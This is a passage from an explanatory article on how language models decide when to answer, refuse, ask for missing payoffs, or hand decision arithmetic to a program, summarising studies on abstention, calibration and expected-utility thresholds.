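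Gu and colleagues then trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. When these models identified a question as unanswerable, they almost always declined to answer it. This approach uses one model for both jobs, whereas Yamin's results favoured using two. Gu and colleagues' models were larger than Yamin's, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, and were trained with reinforcement learning rather than example answers alone. Either difference could explain why a single model was enough.

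More reasoning doesn't solve the problem by itself. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions, half of which call for a refusal or a request for clarification, for instance because of a false premise or missing facts. Turning on high reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna raised its accuracy on the answerable half from 61% to 77% but lowered its rate of correct refusals from 79% to 63%. Three other models showed the same trade-off. If a farmer forgets to mention the price of the water contract, a reasoning model might therefore give a more carefully argued recommendation when it should ask for the price.

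Choosing the right question to ask is another skill. In *QuestBench* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview picked the question that would supply the missing information in more than 90% of school mathematics problems, but in only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. Missing payoffs are an easier case because there are only two, and both can be requested with a fixed form.

### Training the model or using a program

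A program that applies the threshold formula correctly has a belief-conditional decision error of zero, because the measure compares each action with the one the formula gives. If the program takes its probability from a conversation that doesn't mention the payoffs, the payoffs can't distort the belief either. The expected-utility procedure therefore avoids both errors without training.

The program needs the payoffs as numbers, and extracting them from a description can go wrong. In the intervention prompt with a 90.9% threshold, acting costs 100 and prevents a loss of 110. Someone who fails to act when the event happens loses 110 instead of 100, so they are only 10 worse off, and the threshold is 100 / (100 + 10) = 90.9%. A program that took 110 as the cost of failing to act would use a threshold of 100 / (100 + 110) = 47.6% and intervene far too often.

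It is safer to have the model fill in a table of what each action pays in each state, and let the program do the subtraction:

| Action | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | −100 | −100 |
| Hold back | −110 | 0 |

An empty cell would also reveal a missing payoff, and a person could check four numbers faster than a paragraph of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so nobody knows how often small models would fill in the table correctly. Their results on new wordings suggest that extracting the payoffs could be the step most likely to fail. The farmer, who already knows what the water contract costs and saves, can enter those numbers directly.

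Other experiments, on different tasks, have compared training the model with applying a rule outside it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions under a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only above a stated confidence of 65% or 85%. They trained the model itself with reinforcement learning. Separately, they trained a scorer to estimate whether each of the original model's answers was correct, and used a program to withhold answers that scored below the threshold.

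The scorer and program clearly outperformed filtering by the original model's recalibrated confidence. They answered 30.9% of the questions rather than 20.2%, and 14.5% of their answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for filtering. The changes to reinforcement learning had no consistent effect. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the program cut the share of questions it answered from about 41% to 21%. One of the trained models, whose rewards had varied with the threshold, cut its share by only two percentage points.

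Terven and colleagues point to one possible reason. Their training compared several answers to the same question and rewarded the ones that scored above the others. If the model attempted an answer every time, a higher threshold lowered all the scores equally and left the comparison unchanged, so the model received no signal to be more cautious. But the outside rule also had limits. The scorer's estimates transferred poorly to a second set of questions, where the system scored slightly worse than one that never answered.

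A program also did better than fine-tuning in a customer support test in *Bellman Language Models*. Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 of 114 phone problems on its own in a same-day test and 100 after training on successful conversations by Claude Opus 5.5. A program that carried out a plan computed in advance and called the original model only for the remaining turns solved 109. Most of the program's advantage came from never skipping a check or handing the customer over too early, since even a random order of checks worked nearly as well. The result supports using a program for reliable execution more than for expected-utility arithmetic.

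Separating the steps can help even when a model does all of them. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 under a scoring rule that gave no points for a correct answer and deducted one for a wrong answer, so refusing was always best. The models refused difficult science questions only 6% to 42% of the time, but they refused a plain gamble with the same payoffs 93% to 99% of the time. They could apply the payoffs when that was the whole task, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a question.

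Wu and colleagues then split the work into three separate calls, for the answer, the confidence and the decision. When the penalty for a wrong answer to a medical question was eight times the reward for a right one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.16 to 0.48, where 1 means answering everything correctly. With the same three steps in one prompt, it scored only 0.17. When penalties were small, separate calls slightly lowered the average score across models because they led to some unnecessary refusals.

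### Coherent and still wrong

Yamin and colleagues trained models to be self-consistent, and a model that was consistently wrong would score perfectly on both of their measures. Suppose a model puts the failing student's chance of dropping out at 5%. Training teaches it to keep that estimate when it sees the payoffs and to withhold support, because 5% is below the 9.1% threshold. If most such students drop out, the trained model will withhold needed support more often than an inconsistent model that sometimes offers it by mistake.

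*Bellman Language Models* describes a program with the same weakness. It decides what to do when a software test fails at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Withdrawing the latest code change has the lowest average cost only if there is at least a 75% chance that the change caused a real fault. When the program was most confident, it was right 72% of the time (51 of 71 cases), so it withdrew changes when another action would have been cheaper on average. Recalibrating its probabilities lowered the average cost from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure. Fine-tuning a model on its own beliefs would have preserved the error.

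The training results also cover only yes-or-no events, two actions and two costs. The study did not test decisions such as choosing among seven crops with uncertain prices and yields for each, where a model must keep many beliefs steady and combine them correctly. The strongest current models also need this training less, because they already treat different wordings of the same payoffs much alike. Smolin and Wilder fitted a statistical model to these language models' decisions under two wordings, and it accurately predicted their decisions under a third.
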